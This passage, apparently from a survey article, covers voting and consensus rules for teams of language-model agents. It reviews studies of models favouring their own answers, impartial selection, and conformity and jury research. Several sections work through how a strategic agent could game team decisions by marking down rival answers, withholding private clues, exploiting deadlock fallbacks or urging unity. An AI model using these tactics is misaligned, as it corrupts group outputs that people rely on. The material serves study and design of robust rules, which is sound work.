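Agent 2's self-vote moves one vote from plan 1 to plan 2, which reverses the result. If agents 1 and 2 both vote for themselves, the two effects cancel. If all five agents vote for themselves, each plan gets one vote and the tie-break picks the winner.

Universal self-voting does less harm on multiple-choice questions than on free-text tasks, because agents that picked the same option vote for the same answer. The outcome is the same as a plurality vote on the agents' first answers. Free-text answers such as repair plans are rarely identical, so each usually gets only its author's vote.

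### Separating self-preference from quality

A vote for one's own answer isn't proof of bias, since that answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separate the two by comparing how an answer's author and outsiders rank the same text. Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the outsiders' average place for an answer minus the author's own place for it. If $J$ judges rank the answer, judge $k$ puts it in place $r_k$, and judge $a$ is its author, this gives

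$$B_a = \frac{\sum_{k\neq a} r_k}{J-1} - r_a.$$

If the outsiders rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third, the bias is +2. A model doesn't show bias just by writing excellent answers, because the outsiders rank them highly too.

The study, published in September 2026, used 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered all of them. Each model then received all eight answers, without names and in random order, scored them on five criteria and ranked them. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outsiders did (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured themselves. The table shows five of them, with two other measures. Score bias is the score a judge gave its own answer minus the outsiders' average score for that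 answer, on a scale from 0 to 5. The win rate is how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Model | Average place, all judges | Answer Rank Bias | Score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (122 billion) | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
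| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion) | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Win rate mixes self-preference with answer quality. Claude Opus 5 looks the most biased by this measure, but other judges also ranked it first. The Qwen models look unbiased, but they ranked their own weak answers higher than any other judge did. Score bias mixes self-preference with strictness. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher.

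Answer Rank Bias slightly overstates how far judges move their own answers. A judge that lifts its own answer by $x$ places pushes the other seven down by $x/7$ on average. When all eight judges do this, the gap between the rank an author gives its answer and the average rank outsiders give it is $8x/7$, so a gap of 1.22 means that judges lifted their own answers by about 1.07 places.

Judges also favoured the other model from their own company. They ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the preference for a sibling. Combined with the earlier average of 1.22, it roughly suggests that a model ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher. Leaving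 out self-votes would therefore remove only part of the bias in a team with several models from one company.

The measure cannot show whether the author or the outsiders judged the answers correctly. A judge that values detailed sourcing will probably write well-sourced answers and rank them highly, so a preference for its own answers can reflect a consistent standard as much as a bias. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, and each model answered and judged only once.

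### When the preferred answer is right

Earlier studies found the same tendency in older models. Ansari and colleagues report that Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found significant self-preference in GPT-4 in 2024. Compared with people, the judges in that work also gave higher ratings to text with low perplexity (text that a model finds predictable). A model usually finds its own text predictable, so it could favour that text without recognising it as its own. Much of the early work used tasks such as summarising news, where no objective test could show whether the favoured answer was better.

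Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven open models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with the models' names hidden and the answers shown in both orders. The researchers then looked at the questions that only one of the two models got right. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was right 96.6 per cent of the time. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent of the time on general knowledge.

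These figures are compatible because the model was rarely the one that was wrong. Suppose it is right on 96 of 100 such questions. If it always picks its own answer when it is right, and does so 86 per cent of the time when it is wrong, then 96.5 per cent of its self-preferences are justified. A judge that always picked its own answer would reach 96 per cent. The high share of justified self-preferences therefore reflects how well the model answers questions, and is weak evidence that it can judge answers.

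The 86 per cent may not reflect self-preference either, because a model that miscalculates may repeat the mistake when it judges and so prefer any answer with the same wrong result, whoever wrote it. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the model votes for its own wrong answer on the questions where the team most needs its members to correct one another.

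Letting judges reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the harmful preference, and models trained to reason at length showed the least. The reduction was larger in mathematics and programming than in general knowledge, perhaps because reasoning lets a judge recheck a calculation but doesn't supply missing facts.

### Preference for a name

A judge might also favour an answer because it believes the answer is its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to test how models respond to their own names. In the main task, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and wrote one of two model names next to each. The table shows how often GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT, where 0.5 means no preference.

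| What GPT-4o had to go on | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Programming interface, no identity given | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Told that it was ChatGPT | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Told that it was the rival | 0.004 | 0.002 |

GPT-4o often couldn't identify itself when the prompt didn't name it, and its self-preference disappeared. When the researchers gave it a false identity, it preferred that identity instead.

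The effect carried over to practical judgments, though it was smaller. GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When assigned the ChatGPT identity, it rated a chatbot running on GPT at 4.77 and one running on Gemini at 4.61. When assigned the Gemini identity, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. Across 24 such comparisons of job candidates and products, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20. No model in these experiments judged an answer it had written.

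Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, found no such effect when they swapped the names on real answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose sets of security measures for seven attack scenarios at up to four budget levels. They then graded these choices on six levels from "very bad" to "excellent", first without names and then with the names exchanged, so that Claude, for example, graded ChatGPT's choice under the label "Claude". Over 108 comparisons, putting the judge's own name on a rival's work did not change the grade on average (0.0 levels). The change ranged from −0.26 levels when Gemini was the judge to +0.33 when ChatGPT was.

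The judges did respond to other labels. Calling a deliberately poor choice the "optimal defender" raised its average grade by 1.68 levels. A strategic member that can label or describe its own answer may therefore gain more from praising the answer than from revealing who wrote it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lehr and colleagues told the models who they were, while the prompt that Malacaria and Zhang outline casts the judge as a cybersecurity expert and doesn't name its model, so the judge has no reason to favour that name. The relabelling test also removed the main cause of bias in the medical study, since every judge graded text it had not written, labelled with the judge's own name. The test found no preference for the name, but it did not measure preference for the judge's own writing.

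### Hiding names and leaving out self-votes

The medical study compared judging with and without names on the same 200 questions. The average bias was +1.24 places when judges saw no names and +1.15 when they did. Removing names is easy and guards against identity effects like those Lehr and colleagues found, but it did not reduce the larger preference. A strategic member can also recognise its own text if it remembers what it wrote.

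Leaving out every agent's rating of its own answer removes the direct effect of self-preference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Judge Themselves* with six OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024. The models answered questions, and then each ranked all six answers without seeing which model wrote them. For each question, the researchers combined the rankings with the Kemeny method, once including each model's ranking of its own answer and once excluding it. The table gives the average place of the two leading models.

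| Questions | GPT-4o, self-ranks in | GPT-4o, self-ranks out | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-ranks in | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-ranks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Mathematics | 2.24 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.33 |
| Chinese | 2.40 | 2.66 | 1.82 | 1.90 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that combining rankings greatly reduces the influence of self-preference. This holds for four of the five models, whose average places moved by at most 0.14 when the researchers left out the self-ranks. Claude 3 Opus, for example, ranked itself 0.86 places higher than its peers did on the general questions, but its combined place hardly changed. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept much of its advantage, and its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics disappeared without the self-ranks. The averages imply about 50 questions in each set, so this change of leader may not be reliable.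 However, it is consistent with how a Kemeny ranking behaves, since a small shift in the ballots can change the ranking when two options are nearly tied.

Ratings by others can also be more accurate than self-ratings. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. On the TruthfulQA questions, a model's average score from its 11 peers had a correlation of 0.904 with its accuracy, compared with 0.538 for the average score it gave itself.

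These correlations describe 12 models' averages over many questions, whereas a team has to choose one answer to one question. Margalit and colleagues also compared peer scores with one person's ratings for 540 individual answers to questions the models had written, and the correlation was only 0.520. Peer scores are therefore better established as a way to find the strongest model than the best answer to a given question.

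### Impartial selection

Even when self-ratings are left out, an agent can improve its chances by changing its ratings of others. A selection rule is impartial if no agent's ballot can affect whether its own answer wins. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies such rules in a setting where agents vote for one another and each cares only about being selected. It proves that no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has any fixed share, however small, of the votes received by the most popular agent.

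To see why, suppose every agent except agents 1 and 2 votes for nobody. If only one of these two votes for the other, the rule must select the one who received the vote, because anyone else would have no votes. If they vote for each other, the rule has to leave one of them out, say agent 2. But agent 2 could then withdraw its vote and win, so the rule isn't impartial.

A voting rule can prevent agents from helping themselves win by randomly dividing them into voters and candidates, counting only the voters' ballots, and selecting the candidate with the most votes. Voters cannot win, and candidates' ballots don't count. The most popular agent is a candidate half the time, and on average half its supporters are voters, so the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as that agent. A better design that selects a single winner could at most double that guarantee.

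In a small team, assigning agents to groups at random often prevents the plan with the most honest support from winning. In the example with five repair plans, plan 1 has the most honest support but wins in only about 42 per cent of draws when a coin toss assigns each agent to a group. Plan 2 wins about a third of the time, and a plan that nobody voted for wins about a quarter of the time, usually because the agents that wrote plans 1 and 2 are both voters.

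Using separate judges, as DecentLLMs does with its workers and evaluators, avoids the lottery but requires more model calls. The judges also need to come from other model families if the preference for models from the same family matters.

Impartiality protects only against agents that promote their own answers. An adversarial voter trying to get the team to adopt plan 4 can still vote for it when the draw makes agent 4 a candidate. Two authors can also agree to support each other whenever one is a voter and the other a candidate.

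### Marking down rivals

If the team bans self-votes, agent 2 can still vote for plan 5 even though it prefers plan 1. Plans 1 and 2 then tie with two votes each, whereas plan 2 would have lost if agent 2 had voted honestly. The ban halves the effect of agent 2's dishonesty, because the agent can take a vote from plan 1 but can't add one to its own plan.

Scores give a strategic agent finer control. Suppose each plan's score is the average of the scores from its author's four peers, and every honest peer gives plan 1 an 8 and plan 2 a 7. If agent 2 gives plan 1 a 3, plan 1's average drops to 6.75 and plan 2 wins with 7. The median would have kept plan 1 ahead at 8, but only because the other three peers agree. With 11 peers and a scale from 1 to 10, as in the study by Margalit and colleagues, one judge can still lower a rival's average by up to 0.82 points.

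Margalit and colleagues adjusted the scores for each judge's general severity, and no model moved more than two places. This adjustment would cancel the effect of an agent that marked every rival down equally, but not of one that gave a low score only to its strongest rival, because that agent would look like an honest judge with an unusual opinion.

Comparing answers in pairs and ignoring both authors' ballots limits the tactic further, because agent 2 then has no vote between plans 1 and 2. Agent 2 can still rank plan 1 below plan 3, and if that makes plan 3 beat plan 1, the result may be a cycle that benefits plan 2. The rule also leaves only three voters for each pair in a team of five, so any other biased voter counts for more.

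A biased agent and a strategic agent can cast the same ballot but respond differently when the rules change. The bias in the medical study persisted with or without a scoring guide and with or without names, so a designer could measure it in advance and allow for it. If the team stops counting self-ratings, a biased but honest agent still rates the others sincerely, while a strategic agent would start marking down its rivals, mainly when its own answer had a chance of winning.

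None of these experiments gave the judges a reason to want their own answers to win, so they do not show how often language models mark down rivals. An experiment could test this by promising agents a reward if the team chose their answer, then comparing how they score the same rival text when their own answer is competing and when it isn't. An agent with only a fixed preference for its own style should give the rival the same score both times.

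## Experiments that compare voting and consensus in the same team

A designer who distrusts ballots could instead let the agents talk until enough of them agree. To measure the effect of that change, Kaesberg and colleagues tested both procedures on the same team of three agents, all running on the same Llama 3 model and each playing an expert suited to the question. They compared four ballots (single vote, ranking, approval and cumulative points) with three consensus quotas, ranging from a majority to unanimity.

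### Where each procedure led

With the smaller of two models, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning tasks, while consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. The table shows both models on all six tasks. Scores are percentages of right answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, where they measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The voting averages leave out approval voting, which often reached no decision.

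| Task | 8 billion parameters, voting | 8 billion, consensus | 70 billion, voting | 70 billion, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
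| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The 13.2 points are the average of voting's leads on MuSR (26.4 points), SQuAD 2.0 (13.1) and StrategyQA (0.2). Two thirds of the total comes from MuSR, and Kaesberg and colleagues explain in an appendix that the smaller model failed to follow the MuSR prompt when it worked alone or under consensus. The larger model followed the prompt, and voting's lead on that task disappeared. If the MuSR lead is counted as zero, voting's average lead on reasoning tasks drops to 4.4 points, nearly all from SQuAD 2.0.

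Agents should reply "unknown" to SQuAD 2.0 questions that have no answer in the text. Voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus on the unanswerable ones, where stricter quotas did better still. Consensus teams may just be more likely to reply "unknown", in which case the share of unanswerable questions would determine which procedure scores better overall.

Consensus has only a small lead over voting on knowledge tasks. On MMLU and GPQA, the lead was no larger than the usual variation between runs, and with the larger model the average lead shrank to 0.7 points. On four of the six tasks, a single agent using the larger model and reasoning step by step beat the average of both kinds of team.

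The agents also talked for longer under voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus. Voting teams had to discuss for three rounds before their first ballot, while consensus teams stopped as soon as enough members agreed. On MMLU, 80 per cent of the discussions that required a majority to agree ended in the first round, so many consensus answers were probably first drafts that the other agents accepted. The extra discussion probably did not cause voting's lead, because in a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to ten.

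The team size also makes the quotas harder to compare. Two agents out of three are 66.7 per cent of the team, which meets both the "more than half" and the "more than 66 per cent" quota. The two quotas produced discussions of almost identical length, as expected if they were the same rule.

Approval voting failed because the agents often approved every answer, which produced ties. On MMLU, 59 per cent of its discussions reached the five-round limit without a winner, compared with 1 per cent or less for the other three ballots. According to the description of the software, the first agent's answer then stands. If so, a strategic member that speaks first gets its answer adopted in every deadlock, and it can help to create a deadlock by approving everything. The scores raise doubts about whether the software applied this fallback, though, because with the larger model, approval teams scored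 50.2 per cent on MMLU and a single agent scored 72.7 per cent.

### Does consensus resist a single manipulator?

Kaesberg and colleagues say that consensus is less open to manipulation or error by any single agent, because several agents have to check a statement before the team accepts it. They did not test this with a strategic member. Their evidence that voting is easy to trick is a transcript in which three honest agents make a mistake.

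According to the text in that transcript, biodiversity supports drug discovery and "medicinal resources", but the question is about "economic resources", so the correct answer is "unknown". All three agents answered "biodiversity" in some form and then voted for the same version. The correct answer was not on the ballot, so no voting rule could have chosen it.

A second transcript is closer to manipulation. The text describes where certain short words must go in a Czech sentence, but the question asks about English. An agent playing a linguist still proposed an answer. After the discussion, the other two agents each gave "unknown", the correct answer, as their own final answer, but then both voted for the linguist's. If a program had counted the agents' final answers instead of having them vote, "unknown" would have won two to one.

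The linguist made an honest mistake, but a strategic member could win in the same way. Consensus would probably not have prevented the wrong answer, because two agents had already agreed on a version of it by the end of the first round, which was enough for a majority quota.

The researchers planted errors only in a separate test, where agents saw a finished answer and said whether they agreed with it. Agents rejected 75 per cent of the wrong answers written by a different model, so a quarter passed the kind of check that consensus relies on. The test did not vary the decision rule, and no agent defended the wrong answers.

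One of the study's new designs, Collective Improvement, could limit a strategic member more directly because it leaves little room for argument. The agents never exchange messages. Each one writes an answer alone, sees only the others' latest solutions, and revises its own before the vote. In honest teams, the design raised average accuracy on StrategyQA from 58.3 to 65.7 per cent, but nobody has reported how it performs under attack.

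### Model size in a legal test

*L-MAD* repeats the comparison on 264 yes-or-no questions about whether an article of Japanese law supports a statement. Its consensus teams needed unanimous agreement, or two-thirds agreement once they reached the round limit, and its voting teams ranked the members' answers. The last column of the table shows a simpler method, in which one model answers three times independently and the majority answer wins.

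| Model | Consensus | Voting after discussion | Three separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 88.5% | 84.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

Consensus scored higher than voting with the two larger models, and voting scored higher with the two smaller ones. The gaps were between two and four points, or about six to eleven questions, and the voting score of the 30-billion-parameter model varied by about three points between runs. Four models are also too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. With the strongest and weakest models, three separate answers without discussion scored higher than either kind of debate.

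*L-MAD* explains the result for small models by saying that voting keeps one mistaken agent from leading the team to a wrong verdict, whereas agents under consensus tend to adopt the first line of reasoning they see. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the same protection to consensus. Both explanations are guesses based on the accuracy of honest teams, and neither study tested them by deliberately adding a mistaken agent.

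### Teams that fail to agree without an opponent

The consensus teams in these two studies only had to say whether they accepted an existing answer. Agreement is harder when agents start from different positions. In the game that Berdoz and colleagues designed, each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and the team has 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number over another.

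In 600 runs without an adversary, only 41.6 per cent ended in valid consensus. Teams using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, compared with 15.8 per cent for teams using the 8-billion-parameter version. Success fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. Warning agents that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, even though there were none. Adding such a warning to protect a team may therefore make agreement harder for honest agents.

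Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest agents on the larger model. Even one adversary sharply reduced valid consensus. Most failed runs timed out, and few ended on a wrong number.

One adversary among nine agents cannot block the result with its vote, because six votes to stop are enough and the honest agents have eight. Its messages must have caused the harm, perhaps helped by a line in the honest agents' instructions saying that all agents must propose the same value to win. An honest agent that takes this line literally will wait for the adversary to propose the same value. With three or four adversaries, the quota rises to eight, and every honest agent has to vote to stop.

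The adversaries had instructions to prevent agreement, so they had no particular number to promote. They seldom steered the team to a wrong value, but this is weak evidence about a self-interested member with a favourite answer.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* also reports that agents failed to agree, even where theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm would succeed. Longer discussions did not solve the problem. Filtering out extreme messages improved agreement, but how much depended on how robust the communication graph already was.

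### When members withhold their dissent

Agents may agree easily because some of them withhold their disagreement. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) model how this affects a team choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent holds a private belief, makes a public statement, and in every round sees what the others stated.

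If the visible majority contradicts an agent's belief, the agent withholds its dissent and repeats the majority's answer with probability $c$. If it does so, it adopts that answer as its own belief with probability $a$. An agent that states its belief reconsiders it with a probability equal to $\rho$ times the share of visible statements that contradict it. If it reconsiders, it reaches the right answer with probability $r$.

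Suppose that nearly everyone in a large team is wrong, apart from 100 agents, and that $a = 0.5$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$. If $c = 0.3$, the next step goes as follows:

- Thirty of the 100 withhold their dissent. Half of them adopt the wrong answer, so 15 still believe the right one.
- Seventy state the right answer. Everyone they see contradicts them, so all 70 reconsider, and 56 end up right again.
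- Their 70 statements lead about 70 wrong agents to reconsider, and 56 of those switch to the right answer.

The 100 right agents have become 15 + 56 + 56 = 127. If $c = 0.7$, the same steps give 35 + 24 + 24 = 83, and the right answer dies out. In general, the number of right agents is multiplied by

$$\Lambda(c) = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \rho(2r-1).$$

The factor is above 1 whenever $c$ is below the critical rate

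$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

Here $\gamma = 0.6$ and $c^* = 0.6/1.1 = 0.545$. Other agents react to a statement one round after the speaker forms the belief behind it. This delay slows the growth to a factor of about 1.18 per round and the decline to a factor of about 0.87, but it doesn't change the critical rate.

Below that rate, discussion can bring a large team to the right answer even when most agents start out wrong. Above it, the result depends on single-agent accuracy, the share of agents that are right before they talk. In the model, with $c = 0.7$ and each agent seeing three statements, a large team reaches the right answer if 45 per cent of agents start out right, and the wrong one if 40 per cent do. A majority vote without discussion would fail in both cases.

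The model assumes that agents who reconsider usually find the right answer. If $r$ is one half or less, $\gamma$ is zero or negative, and discussion cannot correct a wrong majority even when everyone speaks openly.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the prediction with nine language models in teams of five. The agents chose between two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, while private notes, taken together, favoured the stronger one. To measure withholding, the researchers asked each agent for its answer in a separate private query and compared it with its public answer. They don't claim that the private answer is what a model really believes.

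Teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate lay above their critical rate. The same held on two of three other benchmarks, but the relation was unclear on the third. Agents withheld more when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. Forcing them always to repeat the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Forbidding them to withhold raised the gain for only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the others already gave the same answers in private and in public.

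None of these teams contained a strategic member, but the model gives some idea of what one could do. In a team of five, an agent with the right answer faces a wrong majority when three of the other four state the wrong answer. If one of those three is an adversary, only two honest members need to be mistaken. A strategic member might also raise the withholding rate by appealing to unity, though in the experiment the call for cohesion came from the agents' instructions, not from a teammate.

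### Changing only the counting rule

To show which rule best limits a strategic member, an experiment must keep the team and the attack fixed and change only how the program combines the ballots. Few experiments come close to this. The closest is in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024). Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 each ranked the options of a multiple-choice question without discussion, and a program counted the rankings under several rules.

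With honest GPT-4 agents on MMLU, the voting rule hardly affected accuracy. Plurality scored 82.5 per cent, and Borda, instant runoff and three other ranked rules all scored 81.9. As voters casting random ballots replaced the agents one by one, most rules kept their accuracy until about four of the ten voters were unreliable, then fell towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Plurality did well compared with the more elaborate rules. The "informed dictator" method, in which one agent reads all the ballots and decides alone, collapsed first.

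Random ballots are a much weaker threat than strategic ones because they are spread over all the options. Suppose a question has four options, and four honest agents vote for A and two for B. Four random ballots add one vote to each option on average, so A still leads five to three. If those four ballots all go to B instead, B wins six to four.

Random ballots also rarely exploit the weakness of the Borda count, since only two of the 24 rankings of four options put B first and A last. So the good result for plurality against random voters doesn't show how the rules would compare against a member that chooses its ballot deliberately.

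Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark for that comparison. It contains 600 small elections under five rules, and in half of them a false ballot would give the tested voter a better result. The model plays one of five voters, sees the other four ballots, and receives one of four prompts, which range from a request for sincerity to advice to get the best possible winner. They have published the design but no results from language models, and they found no peer-reviewed study that measures the same thing.

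In the benchmark elections that a voter can manipulate, a ballot chosen at random would succeed 29.9 per cent of the time under instant runoff, 26.9 per cent under plurality and 12.8 per cent under Borda. These figures don't show which rule is safest, because the benchmark contains the same number of manipulable elections for each rule, however rare such elections are in practice.

Evidence from simpler programs points the other way. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information about the other ballots. The networks learned to manipulate Borda fairly easily but had difficulty with instant runoff. A voting rule can be hard to exploit without knowing the other votes, even if many false ballots would work.

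Two experiments described earlier are also not direct tests. *The Consensus Trap* varied whether the agents talked but not how the program counted their votes, and Jo did not run the quota votes.

The choice between plurality, rankings, approval and quotas for a team that may contain a strategic member therefore rests mainly on theory, most of which describes members that vote without first trying to persuade one another.

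## Human juries and minorities as a guide to agent teams

Voting theory leaves out persuasion, which psychologists have studied in human groups since the 1950s. In many of their experiments, some group members are actors who follow a script, much as an adversarial agent follows its prompt.

### One person against a unanimous majority

Solomon Asch, an American psychologist, seated one participant among six to eight actors. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. On some trials the actors, nearly all of whom answered before the participant, gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants made errors on 36.8 per cent of these trials. The average error rate over 44 close replications was 25 per cent.

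Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and five actors per group, and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. On political statements, 38 per cent of answers followed the group. In an earlier experiment with 90 people, money halved yielding to the group on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. That sample was small, but the pattern makes sense because people who can't judge for themselves have more reason to rely on others when accuracy matters.

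The pressure is real, but people often resist it. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such findings, about three quarters of Asch's participants yielded at least once, yet about 68 per cent of their answers under pressure were independent.

A strategic member needs accomplices, or honest members who are already wrong, to create a unanimous majority. A single ally also helps the person under pressure. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which a unanimous group said they would never go out of their way to help someone if it meant giving up some pleasure. Participants took "go out of my way" to mean risking one's life, and agreed. When one other person sided with them, they kept the ordinary meaning and could resist. An honest dissenter can therefore help a teammate resist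 the majority without convincing anyone else.

### A minority that does not waver

In 1969, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tested the reverse case, in which a minority tries to sway the majority (described in Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, *Minority Influence*, 2016). Groups of six people named the colour of blue slides that differed only in brightness. Two of the six were actors who called every slide green. The other four answered "green" 8.42 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent in a control group. When the actors said "green" for only two thirds of the slides, the figure was 1.25 per cent, too close to the control group's to count as an effect.

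In 1976, Moscovici and Lage compared minorities with majorities on the same task. The table shows how often the real participants answered "green".

| Actors in a group of six | Always "green" | Sometimes "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.07% | 0.75% |
| Four | 40.16% | 12.07% |
| None | 1.22% | |

A consistent minority of two had a quarter of the influence of a consistent majority, and an inconsistent minority of two had none. But when Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) paired each participant with only one actor who kept saying "green", almost nobody openly agreed.

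Moscovici believed that minorities mainly change what people privately think. Moscovici and Personnaz looked for such a change in the colour that participants saw after each slide disappeared, and found a shift only when they presented the actor's view as a minority view. Later researchers found the same shift for majorities. One of them, Martin, noticed that the original blue slide contained a good deal of green, so the shift may have come from participants looking at the slide more closely.

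A 1994 meta-analysis of 97 experiments, summarised by Wood and colleagues, found that minorities produced small to moderate agreement when people were asked directly about the disputed issue. Majorities produced more, whether people answered in public or in private. Majorities and minorities did not differ on indirect questions, where people were less aware of the link to the message. A team's vote is a direct question, the kind on which minorities have less influence than majorities.

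A minority's influence also depends on how it argues. Butera and colleagues report that people openly agreed more with minorities that softened some of their demands than with those that declared themselves "absolutely" in favour of everything. In another experiment, telling participants that the task involved optical illusions removed the minority's influence, presumably because participants then had an easy explanation for its different answer. A strategic member arguing about a question with a checkable answer may lose influence in the same way, since the other members can conclude that it has made a mistake.

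### Dissent as a benefit

A dissenter can also improve a group's work without persuading the others. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), whose experiment Butera and colleagues describe, asked groups of six to find a standard figure hidden inside more complex ones. Two or four members of each group were actors, who named an easy figure and a difficult one, and their difficult choice was sometimes wrong. Participants facing four actors tended to copy both answers. Those facing two found more correct figures that nobody had mentioned, even when the actors were wrong.

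This weakens the case for rules that trim unusual rankings or ignore extreme neighbours, because such rules discard a correct minority along with a dishonest one. Suppose seven honest agents independently answer a two-option question and split six to one. If each has accuracy 0.7, the dissenter is right only 1.4 per cent of the time. If misleading evidence lowers everyone's accuracy to 0.4, the dissenter is right 88 per cent of the time. Discarding outliers therefore does little harm on easy questions and much more on questions where the majority is likely to be wrong.

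### Juries

Unlike these laboratory groups, a jury has to reach a joint decision. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in *The American Jury* (1966), reconstructed first ballots from interviews with jurors. The side that led on the first ballot won in roughly nine trials out of ten. In a 2001 review of later research, Devine and colleagues also concluded that early majorities usually prevail.

In the remaining tenth, the minority won or the jury failed to agree. That tenth includes minorities of up to five jurors, so a lone holdout probably succeeds less often. Kalven and Zeisel found that jurors who held out to the end usually had allies on the first ballot, which fits the effect of a single supporter in the laboratory.

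When a verdict must be unanimous, any juror can block it, but few do. Kalven and Zeisel found that about 6 per cent of juries hung where the law required unanimity, and about 3 per cent where a large majority was enough. Seven honest agents with accuracy 0.7 that vote once under a unanimity rule fail to decide 92 per cent of the time. Jurors are more likely to agree from the start because they hear the same evidence, and they then talk until most dissenters give way. The verdict doesn't show whether those dissenters changed their minds or got tired.

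### Information that one member holds

A lone member may also know something the others don't. In a hidden-profile experiment, researchers give some facts to every member and others to only one, so that the best option looks best only after members pool what they know.

Suppose three agents are investigating the crashed program. All three know the same two clues that point to change B, and each also has a different private clue that points to change A. Each agent sees two clues pointing to B and one pointing to A, so a vote without discussion blames B unanimously. Together, however, the agents have three clues pointing to A and only two pointing to B.

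*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) cites hidden-profile research by Stasser and Titus (1985) and Lu and colleagues (2012) for the finding that groups dwell on what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows. It also cites Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) for evidence that dissent improves decisions in such groups. Dissenting gives members a reason to mention facts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

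A strategic member can exploit a hidden profile by withholding its clue. If one agent does this in the example, the evidence is tied two to two. No robust scoring rule can detect the omission, because the agent has submitted no false score or message. Its vote for B would also look sincere, since it matches the evidence that everyone shares.

### Twelve agents in a jury room

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) used language models to re-enact *12 Angry Men*, the 1957 film in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. Twelve agents received the case file and the film characters' personalities. Another model chose who spoke next, under instructions to give the dissenter regular turns. The program collected votes every twelve turns and recorded a hung jury if no agent changed its vote in three consecutive ballots.

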